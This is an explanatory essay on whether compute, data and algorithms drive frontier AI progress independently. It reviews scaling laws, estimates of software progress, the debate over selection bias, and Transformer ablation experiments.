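# How correlated the main drivers of frontier AI progress are

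## What are the drivers of AI progress, and what does it mean for them to be correlated?

Progress in frontier AI means growth in what the most capable AI systems can do, such as writing working software or answering graduate-level science questions. Researchers usually trace it to three inputs: computing power ("compute"), algorithms and data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, lists these three. It reports that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency has improved two- to sixfold, and training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold. The same inputs appear in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) and in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

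A forecaster can project compute, algorithms and data separately and then combine the projections, but combining them is difficult because the inputs may depend on each other. If they do, a shortfall in one spreads to the others. In 2018, OpenAI described compute as "often complementary to algorithmic advances", and people who follow the field often remark that the drivers are correlated. "Correlated" can refer to several relationships, which have different consequences for a forecast.

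### The drivers and the inputs they share

A driver is any source of capability gains. The three-way list is too coarse for examining how drivers depend on each other, so it helps to distinguish eight.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), in the run that produces a model. A developer can raise it by running the same recipe on twice as many chips. Data is what the model learns from, and a developer can improve it by replacing duplicated web pages with checked solutions to maths problems. Algorithms are the training methods and model design. A better algorithm can reach the same quality on the same chips in a week instead of a month. Multimodal training adds images, sound or video to the text, so that a model can read a photographed receipt. With retrieval, the system fetches relevant documents before it answers, as when a company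 chatbot looks up the staff handbook to answer a question about holidays. With tool use, the model hands part of a job to other software, such as a long multiplication to a calculator. Inference compute is the computing power a finished model uses when it runs. A chatbot that works on a puzzle for a minute before replying needs more of it than one that replies at once. Engineering is the work that keeps everything running, such as tracing a faulty cable that leaves a thousand chips idle.

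Five inputs recur across these drivers. Chips, mostly graphics processors, do the arithmetic. Electricity runs and cools them. Money pays for chips, electricity and people. High-quality data is text, code, images or exercises good enough for models to learn from. Skilled labour ranges from research scientists to the specialists who write and grade training examples. Data is both a driver, because developers can improve it, and an input, because text training, multimodal training and retrieval draw on stocks of good material that somebody has to find or produce.

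### How a language model is made, and where compute enters

Pre-training comes first. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. The model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. It predicts the next token in a passage, and the training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly. This cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

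Each prediction and correction takes an amount of arithmetic roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Training compute therefore rises with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, which is why, as Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) explains, compute, data and parameters typically need to grow together. After 2022, developers adopted the rule of increasing parameters and data in equal proportion, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes as "Chinchilla" scaling. Under this rule, a hundredfold increase in compute goes with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. If compute grows 5 times a year, data should grow by the square root of 5, or about 2.2 times a year, and the reported figure is 2.5. Much of the growth in the quantity of data, as opposed to its quality, may therefore be little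 more than the growth of compute counted a second time.

Post-training turns the raw model into a useful one. Developers train it on good example answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward comes from a human judge or, in areas such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. Bengio and colleagues class this stage as moderately heavy on compute and very heavy on labour. That classification may be out of date for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research guesses that the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o3 used about as much compute as the pre-training of GPT-4, and that compute was a looser limit at the time than the supply of useful practice environments,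 which are a kind of data.

After training, a model needs compute each time someone asks it a question. Every token of its answer requires another pass through the network, so a long chain of reasoning uses more compute than a short reply. Companies also use experiment compute, which goes to research runs whose models they never release. Bengio and colleagues report that most of AI companies' spending on compute goes to research and development.

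The table below shows the inputs to each driver. Chips and electricity share a column because any driver that uses chips also uses electricity. Money buys all the other inputs, so the last column gives its main use for each driver.

| Driver | Chips and electricity | High-quality data | Skilled labour | Main use of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very heavy | Heavy: larger runs take more tokens | Moderate | Chips and power |
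| Data | Moderate; heavy where models generate the data | Is itself the product | Heavy: curators, graders, domain experts | Labelling, licences, practice environments |
| Algorithms | Heavy: experiment compute | Light | Heavy: researchers | Research runs and salaries |
| Multimodal training | Heavy | Heavy: images, sound, video | Moderate | Chips and data |
| Retrieval | Light | Needs a good document collection | Moderate | Building and updating the collection |
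| Tool use | Light to add; heavier for long tasks | Examples or environments with tools | Moderate | Fine-tuning and longer outputs |
| Inference compute | Heavy, and rises with use | Light | Light | Chips and power for serving users |
| Engineering | Light to moderate: test runs | Light | Heavy | Salaries |

The entries on training and inference follow Bengio and colleagues. Those on retrieval and tool use draw on Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimated that such additions usually take less than 1% of the original training compute, but the techniques it studied are now several years old. The other entries are rough judgements.

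Two heavy entries in the same column of the table indicate a possible dependence, which still has to be tested. The dependence exists only if the resource is scarce and the same unit of it can serve both purposes. A chip used to answer customers' questions by day can often run an experiment at night. But a physicist who writes exam problems for a model can't easily replace an engineer who designs chip networks, though both count as skilled labour.

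### Scaling laws, compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

To compare drivers at all, researchers need a common unit, and they have settled on training compute. The choice rests on scaling laws, which are observed regularities between the size of a training run and the quality of the result. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standardised tests) into one capability score per model. A rescaled version of their method produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. They then related the score to compute:

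*C* = *k* · ln *F* + *b*

Here *C* is capability, *F* is training compute in FLOP, *k* determines how much capability rises when compute is multiplied by a given factor, and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP adds as much as going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ but takes ten times as much compute.

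Ho and colleagues estimate *k* at 0.168, the average over three families of Meta's LLaMA models. At that value, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 to the score. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so closing that gap with algorithms and data frozen would take roughly 500 times the compute. But this figure is very sensitive to *k*, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 between the three families. At 0.12 the gap would take about 6,300 times the compute, and at 0.20 about 190 times.

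Scaling laws are also only empirical patterns. Bengio and colleagues warn that they may break down at scales larger than anyone has tried, and that they predict technical scores rather than usefulness. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its improvement was in line with the laws.

The compute-equivalent gain converts any other improvement into this unit. Davidson and colleagues define it as *C′* divided by *C*, where *C* is the training compute of a model with the improvement and *C′* is the estimated training compute that a model without it would need to do equally well. Often they could estimate only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic although GPT-3 had about 20 times its training compute, so the gain on those tests was above 20. The gain would not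 necessarily be as large on other tests, because a tool like a calculator doesn't improve performance on all kinds of tasks, as extra training compute tends to.

A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from better software, where "software" covers both algorithms and data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, then finds an improvement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. The next model uses three times the compute and includes the improvement. Its training compute is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its effective compute is 15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because it performs like a model trained without the improvement on fifteen times the original compute. In the equation above, tripling the compute adds 0.18 to the score and the improvement adds 0.27.

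This addition assumes that the improvement is worth a factor of 5 at every scale. Suppose it is worth 5 at the original budget but 8 at the tripled one. Effective compute is then 24 × 10²⁴ instead of 15 × 10²⁴, and the difference comes from compute and the improvement together. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute rather than a single number. An improvement whose gain changes with scale is a scale-dependent innovation. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, also complicates the accounting. The small model looks remarkably efficient partly because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

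### Four meanings of "correlated"

Sometimes "correlated" means only that two drivers grew over the same years. Elliott Sober's *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001) gives the classic warning that two causally unrelated quantities will be correlated if both keep rising. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reproduces Sober's illustrative figures for eight years. Sea levels are above their average in four of those years, and bread prices are above theirs in the same four. If the two were independent, we would expect an overlap of two years. The correlation coefficient between the two series is 0.99, but between their year-to-year *changes* it is 0.47, which could easily be chance with only seven data points. Compute and algorithmic efficiency have both risen steeply for more than a decade, so a high correlation between their levels was close to inevitable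 and is weak evidence that either affects the other. It does, as Ho and colleagues note, make it hard to attribute past gains to one or the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* explains that a correlation between two events is usually taken to mean that one causes the other or that both have a common cause. An investment boom that buys chips for training runs and for experiments is a common cause of more training compute and better algorithms. More compute may also directly cause better algorithms. The forum post *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* argues that algorithmic innovation needs compute for experiments, and that the efficiency gains might not have happened without the growth in compute. However, a common input can also make drivers move in opposite directions. When the number of chips grows, every use of them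 can grow too, but when the number is fixed, using more chips to serve customers leaves fewer for training.

Two drivers are complements if more of one raises the value of the other, as with the improvement worth 5 on a small budget and 8 on a larger one. For example, Davidson and colleagues note that chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs a model to work step by step, typically helps bigger models more. Two drivers are substitutes if one can replace the other. Economists measure how easily this happens with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when one input cannot replace the other at all and above 1 when it does so easily. Drivers can be complements or substitutes even if they did not grow in the same years.

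Forecast errors can be correlated too. Suppose a forecaster expects compute to grow fivefold in a year and software efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows by a factor of 15. Then investors pull back, compute grows only threefold, researchers run fewer experiments, and software efficiency only doubles, so effective compute grows by a factor of 6. If the two errors were unrelated, compute would sometimes fall short of the forecast in a year when software exceeded it, and the errors would partly cancel. Correlated errors are distinct from shared trends, since two drivers can rise together for a decade while their forecast errors are unrelated.

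Drivers can easily be correlated in one of these senses and not in another. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, dates from 2017, and researchers have since made many small changes to it, such as better ways of encoding word order. Over the same period, the training compute of notable models grew about 4 times a year, so the changes share a trend with compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether they also complement it. They trained a modern Transformer and a "retro" version without the later changes at a range of sizes. The two improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the changes improved efficiency by about the same factor at every scale tested. The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design that the Transformer displaced, did grow with compute. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance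 and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one, which takes more compute to reach. These models were very small, with at most 29 million parameters, so the contrast may not carry over to the frontier. If it does, a halt in the growth of compute would not change the benefit of the small changes, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop widening.

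## Can past progress be divided between compute, data and algorithms?

Researchers can estimate how much compute went into a model and test how capable it is, but they can't directly measure the quality of its algorithms and data. So they estimate how much the growth in compute would have raised capability, and call the rest of the rise software progress. Economists measure productivity in much the same way, as the residual growth in output that extra machines and workers don't explain.

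The method requires one external estimate of how much capability improves when compute increases but software stays the same. This is hard to estimate because compute and software have nearly always improved together.

### The residual method on a smooth trend

Applied to the change over one year, the equation *C* = *k* · ln *F* + *b*, which links capability to training compute, becomes

Δ*C* = *k* · Δln *F* + Δ*b*

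The first term on the right is the contribution of compute, and Δ*b* is the residual. Software progress is exp(Δ*b*/*k*), the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls in a year.

Suppose the best model's ECI rises by 15 points a year while its training compute grows 4x a year, which raises the natural logarithm of compute by about 1.39. If each unit of the logarithm adds 6.5 points, compute accounts for 9 of the 15 points and software for the other 6, so software progress is about 2.5x a year. If each unit adds 5 points, compute accounts for 6.9 points and software for 8.1, so software progress is about 5x a year.

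| Year | Compute (start = 1) | Rise in ECI since the start | Compute + software at 6.5 points | Compute + software at 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 9.0 + 6.0 | 6.9 + 8.1 |
| 2 | 16 | 30 | 18.0 + 12.0 | 13.9 + 16.1 |
| 3 | 64 | 45 | 27.0 + 18.0 | 20.8 + 24.2 |

Both accounts reproduce the series exactly, and so would many others. At 10.8 points per unit, compute explains all the progress and software doesn't improve. At 4 points per unit, software improves almost elevenfold a year. Because compute grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises linearly with time, and no statistical technique can separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. Adding more models that lie on the same trend doesn't help.

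A departure from the trend would help, but it would not be enough on its own to separate compute from software. Suppose compute only doubles in the fourth year and software progress continues at the same rate. The ECI then rises by 10.5 points if a unit of the logarithm of compute is worth 6.5 points, and by 11.5 if it is worth 5. If the true value is 6.5 but an analyst believes it is 5, the analyst sees a rise of 10.5, subtracts 3.5 for compute, and wrongly concludes that software progress has slowed from 5x to about 4x, perhaps because researchers had fewer chips for experiments. To interpret the year correctly, the analyst must already know either the value of compute or whether software progress depends on it.

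### Estimates from the historical record

Real data are less regular than this, since developers train models of very different sizes in the same year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used that variation. They gathered over 400 language models, of which about 231 came with enough information to use, and which dated from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of performance was the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token, on text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. In simplified form, they fitted

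*L* = *A* / (*q* · *N*)ᵅ + *B* / (*r* · *D*)ᵝ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. The multipliers *q* and *r* stand for software, and in the equation they grow by a fixed percentage every year. A model from a later year therefore performs as if it had more parameters and more data than it has.

The central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), an efficiency gain of a little under 3x a year. Projected over 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a 22,000-fold gain from software, while compute grew roughly a million-fold. The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, because the dataset contains no directly observed gain of even 10,000-fold.

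The equation assumes a strong form of independence. Software quality depends only on the date, so it improves at the same rate whether or not compute grows, and it is the same for all developers in a given year. The researchers also tried versions in which the exponents α and β could change over time, which would make the benefit of better software depend on scale. These fitted almost as well as the preferred version, so the data gave little reason to choose between them.

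*Algorithmic progress in language models* used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to divide up the gains from one model to another. The technique adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with its average contribution. Compute scaling accounted for 60–95% of the gains by this measure, and algorithms for 5–40%. Compute's share was about 81% from a 2012 recurrent network, an older design, to GPT-3, and about 93% from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3, with algorithms accounting for the rest.

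Such percentages can differ from the share of progress that would have been lost without each factor. Suppose that more compute alone would raise a score by 2 points, better algorithms alone by 1, and the two together by 6. Compute adds 2 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 3.5. The Shapley value of algorithms is 2.5. These values add up to 6, but without the extra compute the gain would have been 1 point, a loss of 5 rather than 3.5. When drivers are complements, part of the gain comes from combining them, and any division of that part is a convention.

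This division does not count data separately. More data counts as compute scaling, and better data counts as algorithmic progress because the equation cannot distinguish cleaner text from a method that learns more from the same text. Even the two software multipliers were hard to tell apart, and only their combined growth rate was statistically distinguishable from zero. The larger problem, which the paper lists among its limitations, is that developers introduced new algorithms and larger scale at the same time, which makes their contributions "hard to disentangle".

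### Whitfill's objection

If the effects of compute and software cannot be separated using the common trend, the estimate must come from models that departed from it, such as one with an unusually small training set for its year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that these departures are not random. Some developers have better algorithms than others in the same year, and developers choose how far to scale after seeing how well their algorithms work, for instance in small experiments. The size of a training run is then related to the quality of the developer's algorithms, which is missing from the data used for the estimate.

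The resulting error can go either way. If the developers with the best algorithms also train on the most data, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their algorithms to data and underestimates software progress. But a developer whose algorithms already put it ahead may see no reason to pay for more data. In that case, better algorithms are paired with smaller datasets, and the regression overestimates software progress.

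Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and a true rate of software progress of 45% a year. The method returned 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden software quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much software quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate of software progress is too high. Controlled experiments with fixed algorithms put β at about 0.37, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put it at about 0.04. Software progress in the use of data is calculated by dividing by β, so a value nine times too low would make that progress look nine times too fast. Applying the same correction to the whole estimate would shrink it from 3x a year to about 13% a year. Whitfill offers this correction only as a first pass, and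 the 2024 paper has another explanation for the gap, which is that most of its models fall in a range of compute where the competing scaling laws have similar slopes. The correction also looks too large because later studies, which took the value of compute from elsewhere, still found software improving several-fold a year.

### Taking the value of compute from outside the trend

Meta trained each of its LLaMA families at several sizes with one recipe, so the differences in capability within a family should mostly reflect compute. In their 2025 work on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues used these differences to estimate *k*, the slope of capability against log compute. Among the best models of each period, the software term *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With the average *k* of 0.168, that rise is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6x, each year. The estimate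 is 4x with the slope from LLaMA 2 alone and 20x with the slope from LLaMA 3.1.

They also estimated *k* from all the models together, which raised it to 0.22 and lowered the estimate of software progress to 2.7x a year. They had expected a bias in this direction, because later models have better software as well as more compute, so the slope for compute includes part of the benefit of software. A regression on both compute and release date gave 20x. The same dataset therefore supports anything from 2.7x to 20x a year, depending on a choice of *k* that the trend alone cannot determine.

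A more direct method is to look for later models that match an earlier one with less compute. In the median comparison, the compute needed fell about 10x a year, but individual results ranged from 2x to 400x. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be more than 200 million-fold. Estimates also depend on the chosen level of performance. In image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the estimated pace could differ by about a factor of ten between an easy and a demanding threshold. With a demanding threshold, algorithms appear to explain nearly all of the gain, because early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach it.

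Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the residual method to time horizons. They estimated from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families that 1% more training compute goes with a time horizon about 0.45% longer. The residual was about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2x to 37x. This estimate improves on the 2024 one by including gains from post-training. But model families are also an imperfect basis for an estimate, because Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, whereas developers in general have probably kept the ratio of data to parameters closer to constant. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this and got a better fit, though there were still signs that the benefit of compute levels off.

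All estimates from families assume that one value of *k* holds for every recipe, so the residual also includes the growing gains from scale-dependent innovations. Gundlach and colleagues suspect this is common, because the compute of notable models has grown so regularly that gains that depend on scale can look like gains that come with time.

Another way to find the value of compute is to look at what research organisations pay for. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, included researchers as an input and used a standard production function:

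*Y* = *A* · *K*ᵅ · *L*¹⁻ᵅ

*Y* is research output, *K* the stock of computing power, *L* the number of people in relevant occupations, and *A* the residual. The exponent α is a different quantity from the α in the loss equation. In a competitive market it should equal capital's share of income, which is about 0.20 in US research and development. If computing power doubles every two years, that growth alone should double output about every ten years. Papers and patents grew at roughly that pace over the long run, but an index of machine-learning benchmark performance doubled much faster, every 2.5 to 3 years.

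The advantage of this approach is that it doesn't derive α from the trend that α is used to explain. But it assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between computing power and researchers. It also assumes that AI research uses a constant fraction of all computing power, an assumption Douglas and Verstyuk themselves doubt. Nvidia's revenue was equal to 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If AI's share of computing rose similarly, some of the recent residual is unmeasured compute.

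### How wide the range is

Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. The estimates for pre-training ranged from about 1.1x to 300x a year, including error bars. Ho accepted that Whitfill's objection was potentially "devastating" for the 2024 result. His best guess was 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. That guess covers post-training, for which there is very little public data on compute.

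| Estimate | Software progress per year | What it assumes about independence |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3x | Software improves with the date alone, and its quality is unrelated to model and dataset size within a year |
| Ho and colleagues, model families | About 6x | Compute has the same value under every recipe |
| Ho and colleagues, slope from all models | 2.7x | Models with more compute do not have better software |
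| Ho and colleagues, compute and date together | About 20x | Differences in software between developers are unrelated to compute |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | About 10x (median) | The cheaper model differs only in software, and the gap is typical |
| Whitfill and colleagues | About 3.5x | Compute has the same value under every recipe |
| Ho's judgement, in Epoch AI's newsletter | 10x (2x to 50x) | No single assumption |

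It seems fairly safe to say that software has improved quickly. Methods with different weaknesses support this, as does a simple comparison in Ho's review. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with about the same training compute. This implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year. But the split between compute and software is far from settled. If compute grows 4x a year, Ho's interval implies that software accounts for between a third and almost three quarters of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms.

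Ho also doubts that new algorithms alone could account for 10x a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs are not that different. Better data may explain much of the gap, and so may a few scale-dependent innovations, whose gains come partly from the growth in compute.

### Why compute and software rose together

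Even a perfectly measured residual would not tell us what caused the software to improve. Whitfill and colleagues illustrate this with their own model, in which experiment compute produces better algorithms:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*¹⁻ᵝ · *E*^λ

*A* is now the software multiplier on training compute, and *E* is experiment compute. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiment compute speeds up research, and β, again a new constant, allows ideas to become harder to find. The growth rate of software eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If experiment compute stops growing, software growth falls towards zero. Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and the residual is 3.5x. In the accounting, software supplies nearly half of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, but in the causal model all of that growth comes from growing compute.

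The model shows what follows if experiment compute is the only input that matters, an assumption the paper calls contestable. The paper tests whether horizons rise steadily with training compute under a fixed recipe. Many other models also predict that rise, so the data can't confirm the assumption.

Better algorithms could also lead companies to use more compute. A method that works well in small trials gives a company a reason to pay for a large run. *Algorithmic progress in language models* raises this possibility for the Transformer: if the design also made it easier to use large amounts of compute, some of the gains that the accounting attributes to scale are partly due to the design.

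A third possible explanation is that investment drives both. Whitfill and colleagues think it plausible that growth in compute and growth in research staff come from the same investment process, and they cite an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6x a year. But investors also put in more money when models improve, so all three explanations can be partly true.

These explanations make different predictions about unusual events. A manufacturing problem might cut the supply of chips while research budgets stay intact. If compute enables algorithms, software progress should then slow after some months. If the two merely share a source of funding, software progress should continue, and might even speed up as companies spend the unused money on researchers. If algorithms attract compute, an unexpected algorithmic advance should raise orders for chips beyond what companies had already planned.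 A general withdrawal of investment would be much less informative, because compute and software progress would both fall whether investment drives each of them separately or buys compute that then improves the software.

Chip shortages rarely change compute alone. A company that expects one may put its best researchers to work on efficiency. Software could then improve because compute is scarce, which would hide a real dependence of algorithms on compute. Whitfill therefore recommends either experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or some event that changes compute without changing the quality of algorithms. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose randomised compute budgets and tests that isolate the role of data. If research teams of similar ability were randomly given different amounts of compute, and the teams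 with more compute found better algorithms, neither shared funding nor good algorithms attracting compute could explain the difference.

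## Do better algorithms pay off only with more compute?

Experiments can test whether an algorithm becomes more valuable as compute grows, which the historical record can't show. Researchers train an old design and a new one on the same text at several compute budgets and check whether the gap between them widens. Gundlach and colleagues did this for well-known changes to language models up to 2023. They compared the LSTM with the Transformer as part of a larger attempt to find the sources of the 22,000-fold software gain in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

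### Taking a Transformer apart

The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers replace one component of a model with an older version and retrain the model. The components included the positional encoding, which gives the model information about word order; normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range; and the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the model's weights to reduce its errors. Most changes had a compute-equivalent gain below 2x, and some made almost no difference.

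Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer, gives 21.7x. When Gundlach and colleagues tested all the changes together against the LSTM, they measured only 7.9x. Some of the improvements are evidently partial substitutes for each other, perhaps because they fix the same weakness in training. Multiplying the gains reported for individual innovations will therefore tend to overstate their combined effect.

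Three further changes were too hard to test in this set-up, so the researchers took estimates from the literature. One was mixture-of-experts, in which only a few parts of the network work on each token, whereas all of a "dense" model does. They put its gain at 2x, that of better datasets at about 3x, and that of better tokenisers, the software that splits text into tokens, at about 1.6x. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9x gives about 76x, which falls short of 22,000x by a factor of 290.

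### From small models to the budgets of 2023

The gap shrinks if some gains grow with scale, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. For the LSTM and for the modern and "retro" Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately and fitted

*L* = 1.9 + *A* · *F*⁻ᵅ

*L* is the loss and *F* is the training compute. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, since nobody can predict text perfectly. *A* and α are constants for each design, and α determines how fast the loss falls as compute rises. α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

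If the modern Transformer gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times as much as it had before (10^(0.093/0.067)) to keep up. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute.

A second gain that depends on scale came from changing how developers split compute between parameters and training tokens, which required no new design. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of any extra compute on parameters. Under their rule, a tenfold increase in compute goes with 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens, whereas the later Chinchilla rule raises both about 3.2-fold. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching to the newer rule, assuming it is correct. By their formula, the gain is about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (their figure for a typical notable model in 2023), and about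 18x at 10²⁴ FLOP.

They then extrapolated all the gains to the 2023 budget. Because gains multiply, the shares in the table are shares of the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, under the older scaling rule | 352x | 72% |
| Older scaling rule to Chinchilla | 3.7x | 16% |
| Other changes, including 2x for mixture-of-experts | 2.6x | 12% |
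| All together | 3,360x | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the gain. The total gain equals about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8x in the 2024 estimate. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained and could come from better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

A developer training at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20x from algorithms, less than the 32x that Moore's law would deliver in hardware over ten years. So companies with large budgets gained far more from the same published ideas than small laboratories did. Compute and the benefit of algorithms can therefore be correlated across developers even if they all know the same algorithms.

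### The choice of baseline

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who uses the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and increases only the compute. The model's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over a dense Transformer stays at 2x.

Neither figure is a mistake. But software progress measured from an old baseline can continue for years without new inventions, so a high past rate doesn't guarantee any improvement over the algorithms developers already use.

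The zero in this example comes from assuming that mixture-of-experts is worth 2x at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) disputes that assumption, citing two scaling studies. One estimated the gain at 7x for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20x for 10²⁰, but both found that it keeps rising with compute. If they are right, the dense baseline would also show growth, and more than 88% of the progress would depend on scale.

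### How reliable the extrapolation is

The largest Transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. That is about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, using the standard approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The 3,360x figure applies to a compute budget about 65,000 times larger.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the total over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's by 25% in either direction. When they kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed at its measured value, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they changed the exponent and left the other constants alone, it ranged from 17x to 2,160,000x. The first test is fairer because the second also changes the losses measured in the experiments. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every case.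 The total also differs between versions of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues gave it as 6,930x in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

The statistical error in each exponent is at most 0.001. Tuning is a more serious concern. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. A well-tuned large LSTM might do better than the fitted curve predicts, which would narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long thought a simple optimiser called SGD was much worse for Transformers than the standard choice, until a later study found settings that made it nearly as good.

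The experiments also leave out much of what developers have improved. They don't compare datasets. The models process only 128 tokens at a time, roughly a hundred words, so the experiments could detect little of the benefit of methods that help with long documents. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, argues that a series of such methods, starting in 2019, made long inputs practical by reducing the memory they require.

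The analysis also doesn't cover anything after 2023, so it excludes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Forethought thinks this technique probably depends on scale as well. A model has to solve a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain from the Transformer changes with compute, but nobody has done the same for reinforcement learning.

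### Sorting innovations by their need for compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had earlier divided innovations into two classes. Compute-independent innovations bring similar gains at low and high compute. Compute-dependent ones bring large gains at high compute but help little, or even do harm, at low compute. The researchers estimated gains from published results, then tested five of the innovations by training models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

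| Innovation | Class | Estimate from published results | Measured, 50 million parameters | Measured, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50x | – | – |
| Mixture-of-experts | Dependent | 7–11x | – | – |
| Sparse attention: each token consults only some earlier tokens | Dependent | 4.8–7x | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention: saves memory when the model writes | Dependent | About 1x in training | 0.67x | 0.93x |
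| Rotary encoding: represents distances between words | Independent | 1.7x | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67x | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| FlashAttention: uses the chip's memory better | Independent | 1x, but 2–4x faster | 1.06x | 1.00x |

The estimate for the Transformer comes from the 2017 paper that introduced the architecture. The estimate is not far from the 77x that Gundlach and colleagues calculated for 2017 budgets by a different method, which makes their curves more believable up to that scale. The evidence for the upper mixture-of-experts figure is much weaker, because it comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, that also differed in their chips and in many other ways.

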